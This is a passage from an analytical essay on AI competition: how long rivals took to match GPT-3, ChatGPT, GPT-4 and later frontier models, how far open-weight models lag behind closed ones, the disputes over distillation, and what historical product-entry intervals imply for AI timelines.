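DeepMind, a London laboratory with the same parent company as Google, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published, but didn't announce it for another year. Anyone relying on public information in early 2021 would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was still ahead. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published Gopher about nine months sooner, and that OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months. If both had published as soon as they could, GPT-3 would have appeared around January 2020 and Gopher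 around March 2021, 14 months apart.

Selling access to a model is closer to what Agarwal and Gort measured. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to selected software developers in June 2020. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, opened a competing service with a model of similar size in August 2021, 14 months later.

### How close was Meta's copy?

OPT-175B barely qualified as a replication of GPT-3. It was about 2 percent less accurate across the 14 tests given to both models, which is right at the limit for a replication. Cottier concedes that this limit is somewhat arbitrary.

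Cottier later told a reader who questioned the result that he probably should have flagged the issue clearly, and that he had missed some important evidence while the report sat unfinished for a few months. One possible defence of the result was that OpenAI had kept improving GPT-3, so Meta's copy was compared with a stronger model in 2022 than it would have been in 2020. Cottier thought this probably made little difference.

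If OPT-175B doesn't count, the wait for an open equivalent was longer than 23 months. Cottier was 90 percent confident that as of 15 November 2022, more than 29 months after the GPT-3 paper, nobody could immediately download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. The closest candidate was GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI. It was probably better than GPT-3, but downloading it required approval.

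### What held the others back

For most would-be copiers, the obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by the difficulty of finding people who had trained models of this size before. Cottier estimates these costs for the original and for Meta's copy:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trials and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
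| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

By these figures, Meta spent about an eighth as much on computing as OpenAI had. That is far below the 65 percent that Mansfield and his co-authors found for industrial products, although their figure covers all costs, not just computing. Part of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Meta also avoided much of the experimenting because OpenAI had published its settings and other developers had released free software for training large models.

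The project itself took Meta an estimated 78 days, compared with 92 for GPT-3. Those 78 days are about a ninth of the 23 months between the two papers. The lag was long mainly because Meta started late, rather than because the work was slow, and meanwhile the copy was getting cheaper and easier to make.

Money and experience could partly replace each other. Cottier estimates that with about $2 million for computing, only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have replicated GPT-3, because the team would have had to make almost no mistakes. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

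EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that Leahy had co-founded, had neither the money nor the staff of a large company. It tried to replicate GPT-3 and got as far as a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of the size. OpenAI's published settings probably saved the group about a month. Withholding code slowed this weaker rival much more than it slowed Meta. The lack of free training software delayed EleutherAI by an estimated two months and Meta by only about two weeks.

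DeepMind and Google already had the computers, engineers and data, but according to Cottier they weren't convinced that a much larger model would be so useful until they saw the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind had been following this line of research closely and took seven months, while Google had paid it less attention and took an estimated 18. Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had published nothing, someone else would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

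Cottier warns that many of these estimates could be several times too high or too low. They also all concern one model. The publication dates are much more certain than the explanations for them.

### ChatGPT: rivals in three and a half months

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an improved descendant of GPT-3, to the public on 30 November 2022. Several competitors appeared in February and March 2023.

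| Chatbot | Opened | Days after ChatGPT | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot | 7 February 2023 | 69 | People on a waiting list |
| Anthropic's Claude | 14 March 2023 | 104 | Approved businesses and developers |
| Baidu's Ernie Bot | 16 March 2023 | 106 | Invited users in China |
| Google's Bard | 21 March 2023 | 111 | People on a waiting list in the US and UK |

Microsoft's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, so it competed for users but didn't show that another company could make the product. The first chatbot on the list to run on its developer's own model was Claude, from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Claude came out 104 days, or 3.4 months, after ChatGPT. That is a twelfth of the average interval of 3.4 years that Agarwal and Gort found for 1967–86.

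The interval between ChatGPT and its rivals is the closest match to the entry interval in the short history of AI, but its length depends on which dates are used. ChatGPT was free until OpenAI announced a paid version on 1 February 2023. If that counts as its commercial introduction, Claude followed 41 days later. An annual directory would have listed ChatGPT in 2022 and its rivals in 2023, giving an interval of one year.

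ChatGPT may not have been the pioneer, either. Meta had put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on the web in August 2022, and Character.AI, a start-up that lets people talk to invented characters, had opened its service that September. Neither attracted nearly as much attention. If they belong to the same market, ChatGPT entered late and took it over, as Golder and Tellis found many market leaders had done.

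Anthropic and Google both had working systems before ChatGPT launched, but had chosen not to release them. Google had shown off a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, and Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022. ChatGPT's success changed their minds about the market. The 104 days between its launch and their competing releases therefore mostly measure how long they took to turn an existing model into a product, rather than how long they took to copy ChatGPT. Much the same happened with the first personal computers.

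### GPT-4: nobody ahead for 352 days

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic opened Claude to customers. Rivals took far longer to match GPT-4 than they had taken to enter the market.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. No later model up to June 2026 held the top score for a third as long.

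The end date is four days early. Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus on 4 March, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a different test called WeirdML, also dates the model to March.

A better reason for caution is that Epoch AI worked out the scores afterwards and counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. A rival could also have been practically level with GPT-4 before it scored higher. Google released Gemini Ultra on 8 February 2024 and claimed it beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Accepting that claim would shorten the lag by only three weeks, to 331 days.

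OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Its lead may therefore have lasted much longer than 352 days, unless a competitor also had an equally good unreleased model. The case of Gopher shows that this can happen.

Two changes since GPT-3 had made the leader harder to catch. GPT-4 was much larger, with 1.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as GPT-3, according to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024). OpenAI had also stopped explaining how it built its models, and its report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's size nor its training method. In every case Cottier studied, the developer had published the design and training settings, but he expected the leading laboratories to become more secretive.

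It isn't clear that rivals were slower after GPT-4 than after GPT-3. DeepMind took seven months to produce a model better than GPT-3, but the public learned of it only after 18 months. For GPT-4 we have only the public date, and 352 days is well short of 18 months. The 352 days can't be fairly compared with the seven months, because DeepMind's model was still private then.

By October 2024, the annual State of AI report had concluded that OpenAI's advantage was mostly gone (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI’s lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*). On Epoch AI's index, however, OpenAI held first place for 194 days in a row from 12 September 2024, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with o1 for 98. Epoch AI's figures measure how long each model led, so they understate a developer's lead when one of its models replaces another.

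### Why the two answers differ

Customers had an alternative to ChatGPT within 104 days of its launch, when Claude arrived. But OpenAI put GPT-4 into the paid version of ChatGPT that same day, so customers who wanted an alternative at least as good as the best version had to wait another 352 days for Claude 3 Opus, or 456 days from ChatGPT's launch.

| Question | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
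| When did the first independent rival enter? | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Claude, 14 March 2023 | 104 |
| When did a rival pass GPT-4? | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, 29 February 2024 | 352 |
| When did a rival offer something better than ChatGPT's best model? | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Claude 3 Opus, 29 February 2024 | 456 |

The first row is an entry interval and the second is a catch-up lag. Both describe the same companies selling to the same customers at almost the same time, but the lag is more than three times as long as the interval. The rivals entered with the products they had, while the leader kept improving its own. A quick entry is therefore weak evidence of how soon a rival will match the leader.

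Only the 104 days can be compared with the historical figures of 33 and 3.4 years. The 352 days are better compared with the 1983 survey of research managers, most of whom expected a competitor to need one to three years to duplicate a major new product. By that standard, Anthropic overtook GPT-4 only a little faster than a typical American manufacturer would have copied a major product forty years earlier.

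### How far behind were open models in 2024?

Claude 3 Opus was a closed model, so customers could use it only through services that Anthropic controlled. The open-weight lag measures how long people who wanted to run a model on their own computers had to wait for one with downloadable parameters.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. According to Time, Epoch's researchers compared the test results of hundreds of notable models released since 2018, and the computing power that went into them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Cottier, who also led this work, had earlier found a lag of 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, or longer if OPT-175B wasn't good enough to count as a match.

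The fall from 23 months to 16 doesn't establish a trend, because there are only two cases and the first was a deliberate copy while the second was a model of Meta's own design. Meta also earned its money from advertising rather than from selling access to AI, which gave it a reason to give its models away that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't share. The open-weight lag depends on whether a company with enough computing power wants to release its work. If Meta had kept Llama private, the lag would have been longer even though its engineers were just as capable.

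Other measures agree only roughly. On WeirdML, too, Llama took more than a year to match GPT-4. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, puts the widest gap at 9.8 months, between Claude 3 Opus and the open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that matched it in December 2024.

Later measurements have replaced the one-year estimate. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a slightly longer lag. Some of the nine-month drop in a single year may come from a change of method, because the newer estimates rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which didn't exist in 2024.

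## 2025 and 2026: rivals match one another within weeks or months

No model since GPT-4 has led for close to a year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a typical record now lasts about three months before another company's model beats it. Open-weight models usually reach a given level two to seven months after the first closed model, depending on the model and the test.

### Days until another company scores higher

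According to Epoch AI, 17 models held the top score on the ECI between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Rivals take longer than that to catch up, because the next record often comes from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5 held first place for 61 days, until the company released GPT-5 Pro. Google didn't pass GPT-5 until it released Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days after GPT-5 came out.

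A list of records also gives only an upper bound on the lag, because it leaves out models that beat an older record but not the current one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro after 126 days, but it never held the top score because OpenAI had released even better models by then. OpenAI set every new record from December 2025 until June 2026, so the list alone would suggest a lag of 180 days.

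The table compares each record since September 2024 with every later model, using the scores that Epoch AI had on 1 September 2026.

| Record-setting model | Released | First model from another company to score higher | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | o3 | 22 |
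| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | 10 June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 112 |
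| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | None by 1 September | At least 84 |

The 98-day lag for o1 comes from Epoch AI's own analysis, which implies that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. The release date in the September data is 31 March, which would make the lag 104 days.

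Four other models set records between GPT-4 and o1-mini, and rivals passed them after 38 to 84 days. Including those four, the median of the 16 completed lags is 90 days, about a quarter of GPT-4's 352 days. The lag doesn't seem to have kept shrinking, though. The median is 78 days for records set in 2024 and about 100 days for those set in 2025 and 2026.

These lags overlap, since Gemini 3 Pro alone ended four of them, so it is also useful to compare how long each company led. OpenAI had the highest score for 590 of the 635 days from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026, or 93 percent. Google led for the other 45 days, first for 22 and later for 23. Rivals matched each of OpenAI's top scores within months, but by then OpenAI had usually scored higher still.

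### Lags that depend on a fraction of a point

Some of the lags depend on tiny differences in score. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out 84 days after o3 and scored 146.91, against 147.06 for o3. Because Grok 4 fell just short, the lag for o3 is 216 days. But Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds models and tests, and in the data it published in May 2026, Grok 4 is slightly ahead, which reduces the lag to 84 days.

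It is just as unclear when a rival passed GPT-5.5 Pro. The news site ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Epoch AI had put Claude Fable 5 one point ahead. In another set of Epoch AI's scores from about the same time, Fable 5 is 0.3 points behind, and in the September scores it is 0.8 points ahead. Each model's score has a margin of error of about three points, so the two are practically level.

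The earlier scores would also shorten three of the lags in the table. Rivals would have passed GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days instead of 126, GPT-5.3 Codex after 70 instead of 112, and GPT-5.4 Pro after 84 instead of 96. The overall median would be between 70 and 80 days. Any single lag could be wrong by months, but "about three months" is a fair summary of them all.

Anthropic set a new record in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. Epoch AI had adjusted the scale again by then, and GPT-4's score had dropped from 126 to 122, so we can't measure the jump by subtracting the September scores from the new one.

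### Two correct answers for Llama

Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to match the original GPT-4, 16 months after GPT-4's release. On the same index, it also slightly outscored GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released only 71 days earlier. OpenAI and its rivals had raised the top score by less than three points between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so an open model that matched GPT-4 was already close to matching GPT-4o.

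For 16 months, only closed models could perform at GPT-4's level. Llama reached a level that closed models had first reached 71 days earlier. Most studies of open-weight models now measure the lag in the second way, which gives a much shorter figure when the leaders have been improving slowly.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied the same method to another index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. He counted back from the day a model's parameters became public to the day a closed model first reached the same score.

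| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

These five lags show no clear trend. The two newest models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo, came out less than a month apart, yet one has the shortest lag and the other the longest.

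The two indexes give the same figure for Llama but not for every model. According to Epoch AI's September scores, Kimi K3 was 133 days behind when the Chinese developer Moonshot launched it in July 2026. The indexes may differ partly because Raschka counts from the day a model's parameters became public, which can be later than the launch.

An open-weight model is usually closest to the leaders on the day it comes out. Its lag then grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. The average lag over every day of the year will therefore be longer than the average over release days.

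### Four months or six

Edwards and Emberson, at Epoch AI, calculated a daily average of this kind for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they matched the best open-weight model available with the most recent record holder that wasn't clearly better. They recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead of the record holder in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

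By this method the average lag was four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The test is lenient, because an open model can pass it and still score lower in 95 percent of the recalculations. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

The average gap in score, 8 points, provides another check on the result. According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closed models take just under seven months to gain 8 points (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9), so the stricter estimate of six months seems more accurate.

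Some measures did suggest that open models were about to catch up. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to the gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on the date in his title. Dborin didn't take the forecast very seriously, because the average gap he measured across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period.

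On 3 December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. He used a different index from the same firm, so this isn't an exact test of Dborin's line, but the gap was still far from zero.

### Does an equal score mean equal ability?

An open-weight model can match a closed model's score without being as useful. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions aren't public. This may be because their developers work harder to raise scores on public benchmarks. But the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models on another company's servers, where a poor setup can lower the score.

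Tests of particular skills also tend to show longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI. That is at the upper end of the four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute reported for such tasks in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

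Kimi K3's ranking depends heavily on the test. The research firm RedMonk compared it with closed models in September 2026, and the Japanese trade publication @IT summarised the results in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Kimi K3 was about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It often came first on tests of long-running tasks but was only tenth on the Vals Index, which is closer to practical office work.

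RedMonk suggests asking when models became good enough for real work. It thinks closed models reached that point in November 2025 and open-weight models in April 2026, or July at the latest. That is a lag of five to eight months, though RedMonk admits the answer depends on what "good enough" means.

DeepSeek-R1 shows that a model's score can be a poor guide to its practical use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That must be an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its money. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. This small difference doesn't reflect how much more useful Kimi K3 was to customers.

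Cloutier and colleagues also argue against judging every generation of models by the same benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Suppose the best model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and its successor answers 97 and can also complete a week-long programming project. A rival that scores 97 four months later is four months behind on the questions but could be much further behind on the project, which the test doesn't include.

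RedMonk cites an estimate that Chinese models accounted for 63 percent of the text that companies processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in the first week of July 2026. At the start of 2025 the share was 4.5 percent. Many customers evidently find these models good enough, but price also matters, because Kimi K3 costs about half as much to use as Claude Opus 4.8. Companies that use OpenRouter may also be unusually willing to switch models.

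The leaders' scores can also be misleading. Claude Fable 5 has filters that pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8, and The Decoder reports that this happened in about 8 percent of the tasks when Artificial Analysis tested it. This gives rivals a slightly lower score to beat. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that independent testers couldn't score Claude Mythos 5, the version without these extra filters, because Anthropic didn't release it publicly.

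### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models are the best-documented case of a single technique spreading between developers. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and generally does better when it works for longer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It said it had trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. But it didn't publish the details of its method, and it hid the models' full reasoning from users.

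DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later, along with its parameters and a paper describing a fairly simple training method. DeepSeek gave a model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and rewarded it for getting them right. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason this way without first studying any worked examples. Its writing was hard to follow, so DeepSeek first trained R1 on a small set of readable examples.

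R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, ahead of o1-preview (135.8) and o1-mini (136.6). But the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December, 34 days before R1, scored 142.7. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it didn't catch up on WeirdML either.

In July 2025, 220 days after o1 came out, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 became the first open-weight model to pass it. DeepSeek had reproduced the technique in about four months, but open-weight developers took about seven months to match OpenAI's finished product.

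Secrecy protected o1 less than we might expect. OpenAI withheld the recipe, but it had named the general method and, by releasing the model, shown that it worked. GPT-3's results had similarly persuaded DeepMind and Google that its approach worked.

### What helps rivals catch up

R1's paper gave every other developer a working method for training a reasoning model, much as OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had given them that model's training settings. Cottier estimated that the GPT-3 paper saved EleutherAI about a month, but nobody has estimated how much time R1's paper saved.

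Experienced staff take know-how with them when they change companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. In 1983, research managers in some industries rated hiring a competitor's employees as the best way to learn its process. The same is plausibly true of training AI models, but there seem to be no measurements of how much sooner a developer catches up after hiring from a rival.

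A later developer can often match an earlier model with much less computing power. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and 93 days later DeepSeek released an update to R1 that got almost exactly the same score. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about an eighth as much computing power for training. These estimates leave out failed experiments, so the difference in total computing power may have been smaller or larger.

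**Distillation** lets a developer train its own model on a rival model's answers to large numbers of questions. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write good examples. DeepSeek's paper on R1 showed that smaller models improved greatly after training on R1's answers. DeepSeek allowed others to distill R1, but the developers of closed models generally forbid it.

A rival can't start distilling a model until it has access to it, and it can learn only from the output it sees. Because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, a rival could copy its final answers but not the reasoning behind them. Distillation can also be one reason training is cheaper. If a rival spends an eighth as much on computing partly because another company's model wrote its training examples, the original developer has paid for some of the saving.

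### The dispute over distillation

In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly distilling American models, @IT reports. The White House also suggested that it might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using Chinese models.

Much of the industry objected. An association of small start-ups opposed a ban, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, published a letter against restrictions on open models. Dell, IBM, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral were among the signatories. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI weren't on the original list, but Google and OpenAI signed the next day. The letter had 235 corporate signatories by that weekend.

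The letter doesn't settle whether the accusations were true. OpenAI might want open models to remain legal and still object to rivals that train on its own model's answers. NVIDIA also has a financial interest in open models, since it sells chips to companies that run them.

Developers of closed models have only limited legal protection against distillation. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's parameters, so developers tend to complain that distillation breaks their terms of service. Those terms bind only the customers who accept them, so developers may find it hard to take action against a rival that got the model's answers from someone else.

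The Decoder reports that Anthropic's filters in Claude Fable 5 cover requests that look like distillation, as well as requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic says the filters affect fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Ordinary users with innocent requests sometimes get an answer from an older model instead.

The public evidence shows that distillation works and that American developers are worried enough to guard against it. It doesn't show how much of Kimi K3's performance came from distillation, or how much later Moonshot would have released an equally good model without it.

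### What slows rivals down

**Computing power.** Developers with little computing power can run fewer experiments and train smaller models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which spent far less on computing than Anthropic in 2025, have never come close to holding a record on the ECI. But computing power alone isn't enough. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored about three points higher. Epoch AI labels both computing estimates speculative, but the difference is large enough that xAI would still have used more even if the estimates were off by a fair amount.

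The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which should slow Chinese developers by limiting their computing power. Even so, Chinese developers make almost all of the best open-weight models. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026. The controls may still have an effect. The American developers with the most computing power mostly keep their best models closed, so a comparison of open-weight models leaves most of those out, and Chinese developers might have been further ahead with more chips.

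Chinese developers' closed models avoid part of this problem. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max beat Gemini 3 Pro's score in May 2026, 182 days after Google released that model. American rivals took 23 days to do so. Export controls could explain some of the difference, but so could money, experience or the choice of which tests to prepare for.

When a developer keeps a model private, rivals cannot test or distil it, and outsiders cannot measure the developer's real lead. Edwards and Emberson warn that leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models, so the measured lag of open-weight models may be shorter than the true lag.

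Open-weight developers have become more cautious about release too. Meta published the parameters of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but published those of Llama 3.1 96 days after announcing it, and later kept Muse Spark closed. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of the largest version of Qwen 3.8 Max. RedMonk believes the reasons for such delays are increasingly commercial.

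### Copying or parallel work?

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Their ECI scores were 155.0 and 156.2, a difference within the margin of error. Neither company could have copied a model the other released that day, so both must have reached the same level independently, or at least from ideas already in circulation.

The same thing happened with reasoning models. The day after DeepSeek released R1, Google released a new version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored slightly higher than o1-preview. Google can't have built it from R1's paper, but both companies may well have been following the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, which had come out four months earlier.

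A few weeks is also too short for much copying. OpenAI passed Gemini 3 Pro 23 days after Google released it. Meta had needed an estimated 78 days to carry out its GPT-3 project, even though it had the original's settings. OpenAI was almost certainly far along with GPT-5.2 before anyone outside Google could use Gemini 3 Pro. At most, Google's release may have persuaded OpenAI to launch sooner.

Short lags can arise even if companies learn nothing from each other. Suppose two companies both improve by 14 points a year and each releases a model every 90 days, with the second company always releasing 30 days after the first. The second company passes the first after 30 days, and the first passes the second 60 days later. The average lag of 45 days comes entirely from the release schedule.

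Now suppose the second company is 3.5 points behind, or about three months' progress. The model it releases after 30 days doesn't beat the first company's, so the second company has to wait for its next release, after 120 days. By then the first company has released something better, so the second company keeps catching up with old models and never holds the record.

This second pattern resembles the history of open-weight models, none of which has ever held the top score on the ECI. Google has held it twice and Anthropic at least three times, which they couldn't have done by copying alone. Parallel work therefore probably explains most of the shortest lags between the leading closed developers. Copying is more plausible for the open-weight models, but a shortage of computing power would also keep them a few months behind.

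Anthropic introduced its filters against distillation with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the next version, Fable 5.1, after 64 days, the shortest lag of the five in Raschka's comparison. If open models kept up mainly through distillation, we would expect such defenses to lengthen the lag. Moonshot may have found a way around the filters, distilled another company's model, or not needed distillation to get that far.

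## What the history can say about AI lead times and timelines

It is tempting to put three figures on one line: the 33-year wait for rivals around 1900, the 3.4-year wait in 1967–86 and the lags of about three months between AI developers today. The line seems to point to very powerful AI arriving soon. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Over the century to 1986, the wait between a new product's first sale and the entry of rivals became much shorter.
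2. It became shorter mainly because know-how spread more easily between firms.
3. The trend has continued since 1986, and it applies to AI.
4. When rivals enter sooner, new technologies also get from idea to product sooner.
5. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will therefore arrive sooner than the history of older technologies would suggest.

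### Testing the premises

The fall described in premise 1 is probably real, but its size is uncertain because each average covers so few products. Premise 2 is plausible but harder to defend, because larger markets, more capable firms and a different mix of products could have produced much the same record. The cause matters for AI lead times because a developer can guard its know-how but has little control over how many other companies have the money and engineers to compete.

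Nobody has extended the series past 1986, so premise 3 is a guess, but we can extrapolate the old trend. If the interval was 3.4 years in about 1977 and kept shrinking by 2.9 percent a year, it would be about a year for a product introduced in 2020 and 11 months for one introduced in 2022. AI21 Labs began competing with GPT-3 after 14 months, slightly later than the trend would predict, and Claude arrived 3.4 months after ChatGPT, much sooner than it would predict. Two cases can't confirm that the trend continued, but they don't suggest that AI was an obvious break from it either.

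The argument fails at premise 4. The entry interval starts at the first sale, so it leaves out the years of work before it. *Incubation of an industry* cites average estimates of 26 to 28 years between a technological breakthrough and the first commercial product. Genetically modified seeds took 18 years and reached the market in 1995, according to Maryland Smith Research (2018).

The time from a breakthrough to competition can shrink without customers getting the product any sooner. Suppose that a breakthrough takes 27 years to become a product, both in 1897 and in 1977. If rivals follow 33 years after the product in the first case and 3.4 years after it in the second, the time from breakthrough to competition halves, from 60 years to about 30. Something like this seems to have happened with household appliances, since Kohli and colleagues found no trend in the time from invention to market.

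Faster entry could delay the first sale or bring it forward. A company that expects rivals within months has less reason to pay for decades of research. But several companies racing to develop the same product may finish it sooner than one working alone.

Without premise 4, the conclusion doesn't follow. The record is no more useful to someone who expects transformative AI to take a long time. The averages of 26 to 28 years cover only technologies that became products, and it isn't clear which AI breakthrough the count should start from.

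### Do rivals make sales take off?

Rival entry could still affect AI timelines indirectly. If competitors make a product cheaper or better, more people buy it, and the revenue can pay for research and computing power for the next version. This effect depends on whether competitors bring in more customers, which is the question for the historical record.

Golder and Tellis emphasised price in *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997), a study of 31 consumer durables. It found that sales of many of them took off when the price was near $1,000, $500 or $100. For recent types of product, takeoff came six years after introduction on average.

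Agarwal and Bayus argued in 2002 that new competitors did more than falling prices to make sales take off. They studied 30 consumer and industrial products introduced over 150 years, from sewing machines to compact disc players. In every market, the number of firms rose before sales did, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* Sales sometimes grew without price cuts, as they did for turbojet engines, whose prices were rising. Agarwal and Bayus think product improvements explain more of the growth, because newcomers improve on the early versions and adapt them to particular groups of buyers.

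The two explanations are hard to separate because entry and prices affect each other. In 2007, Bayus and colleagues estimated both effects together for the same 30 markets. They found that prices fell faster where more firms entered, and that falling prices then discouraged further entry, presumably because firms expected thin profits. Once the model allowed for this, price cuts were associated with a later takeoff, whereas Golder and Tellis would advise a manager to cut prices to bring takeoff forward.

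For entry itself, they estimate that sales were almost five times as likely to take off in any given year when the yearly share of manufacturers that were new was ten percentage points higher (e^(15.56 × 0.1) = 4.7). I would not take that number at face value, because every manufacturer is new in the first year, which pushes up the average for short introductory periods. If a tenth of manufacturers are new in each later year, the average share is 55 percent over two years and 14.5 percent over twenty. Products that took off quickly would therefore show a high average share of new firms even if those firms had done nothing to cause the takeoff.

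Bayus and colleagues replaced the actual shares with shares predicted from other data, chiefly the growth of patents. This may not solve the problem, because they measured the percentage growth of a running total. That percentage tends to be highest while the total is still small, so short periods would again score highest.

The order of events is better evidence because it doesn't depend on these averages. If the number of firms rose before sales in all 30 markets, growing sales can't have attracted the first wave of entrants. But firms may have entered because they correctly expected sales to grow, in which case demand would have risen even if many of them had stayed out.

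Chatbots don't fit the order seen in the 30 older markets very well. Google and Anthropic released their own systems because ChatGPT had become popular, so a large number of users came before most of the competitors. Competition may still have widened use later by lowering prices and giving customers more choice, but the older markets don't prove that chatbots needed rivals to become popular.

### How quickly customers change the way they work

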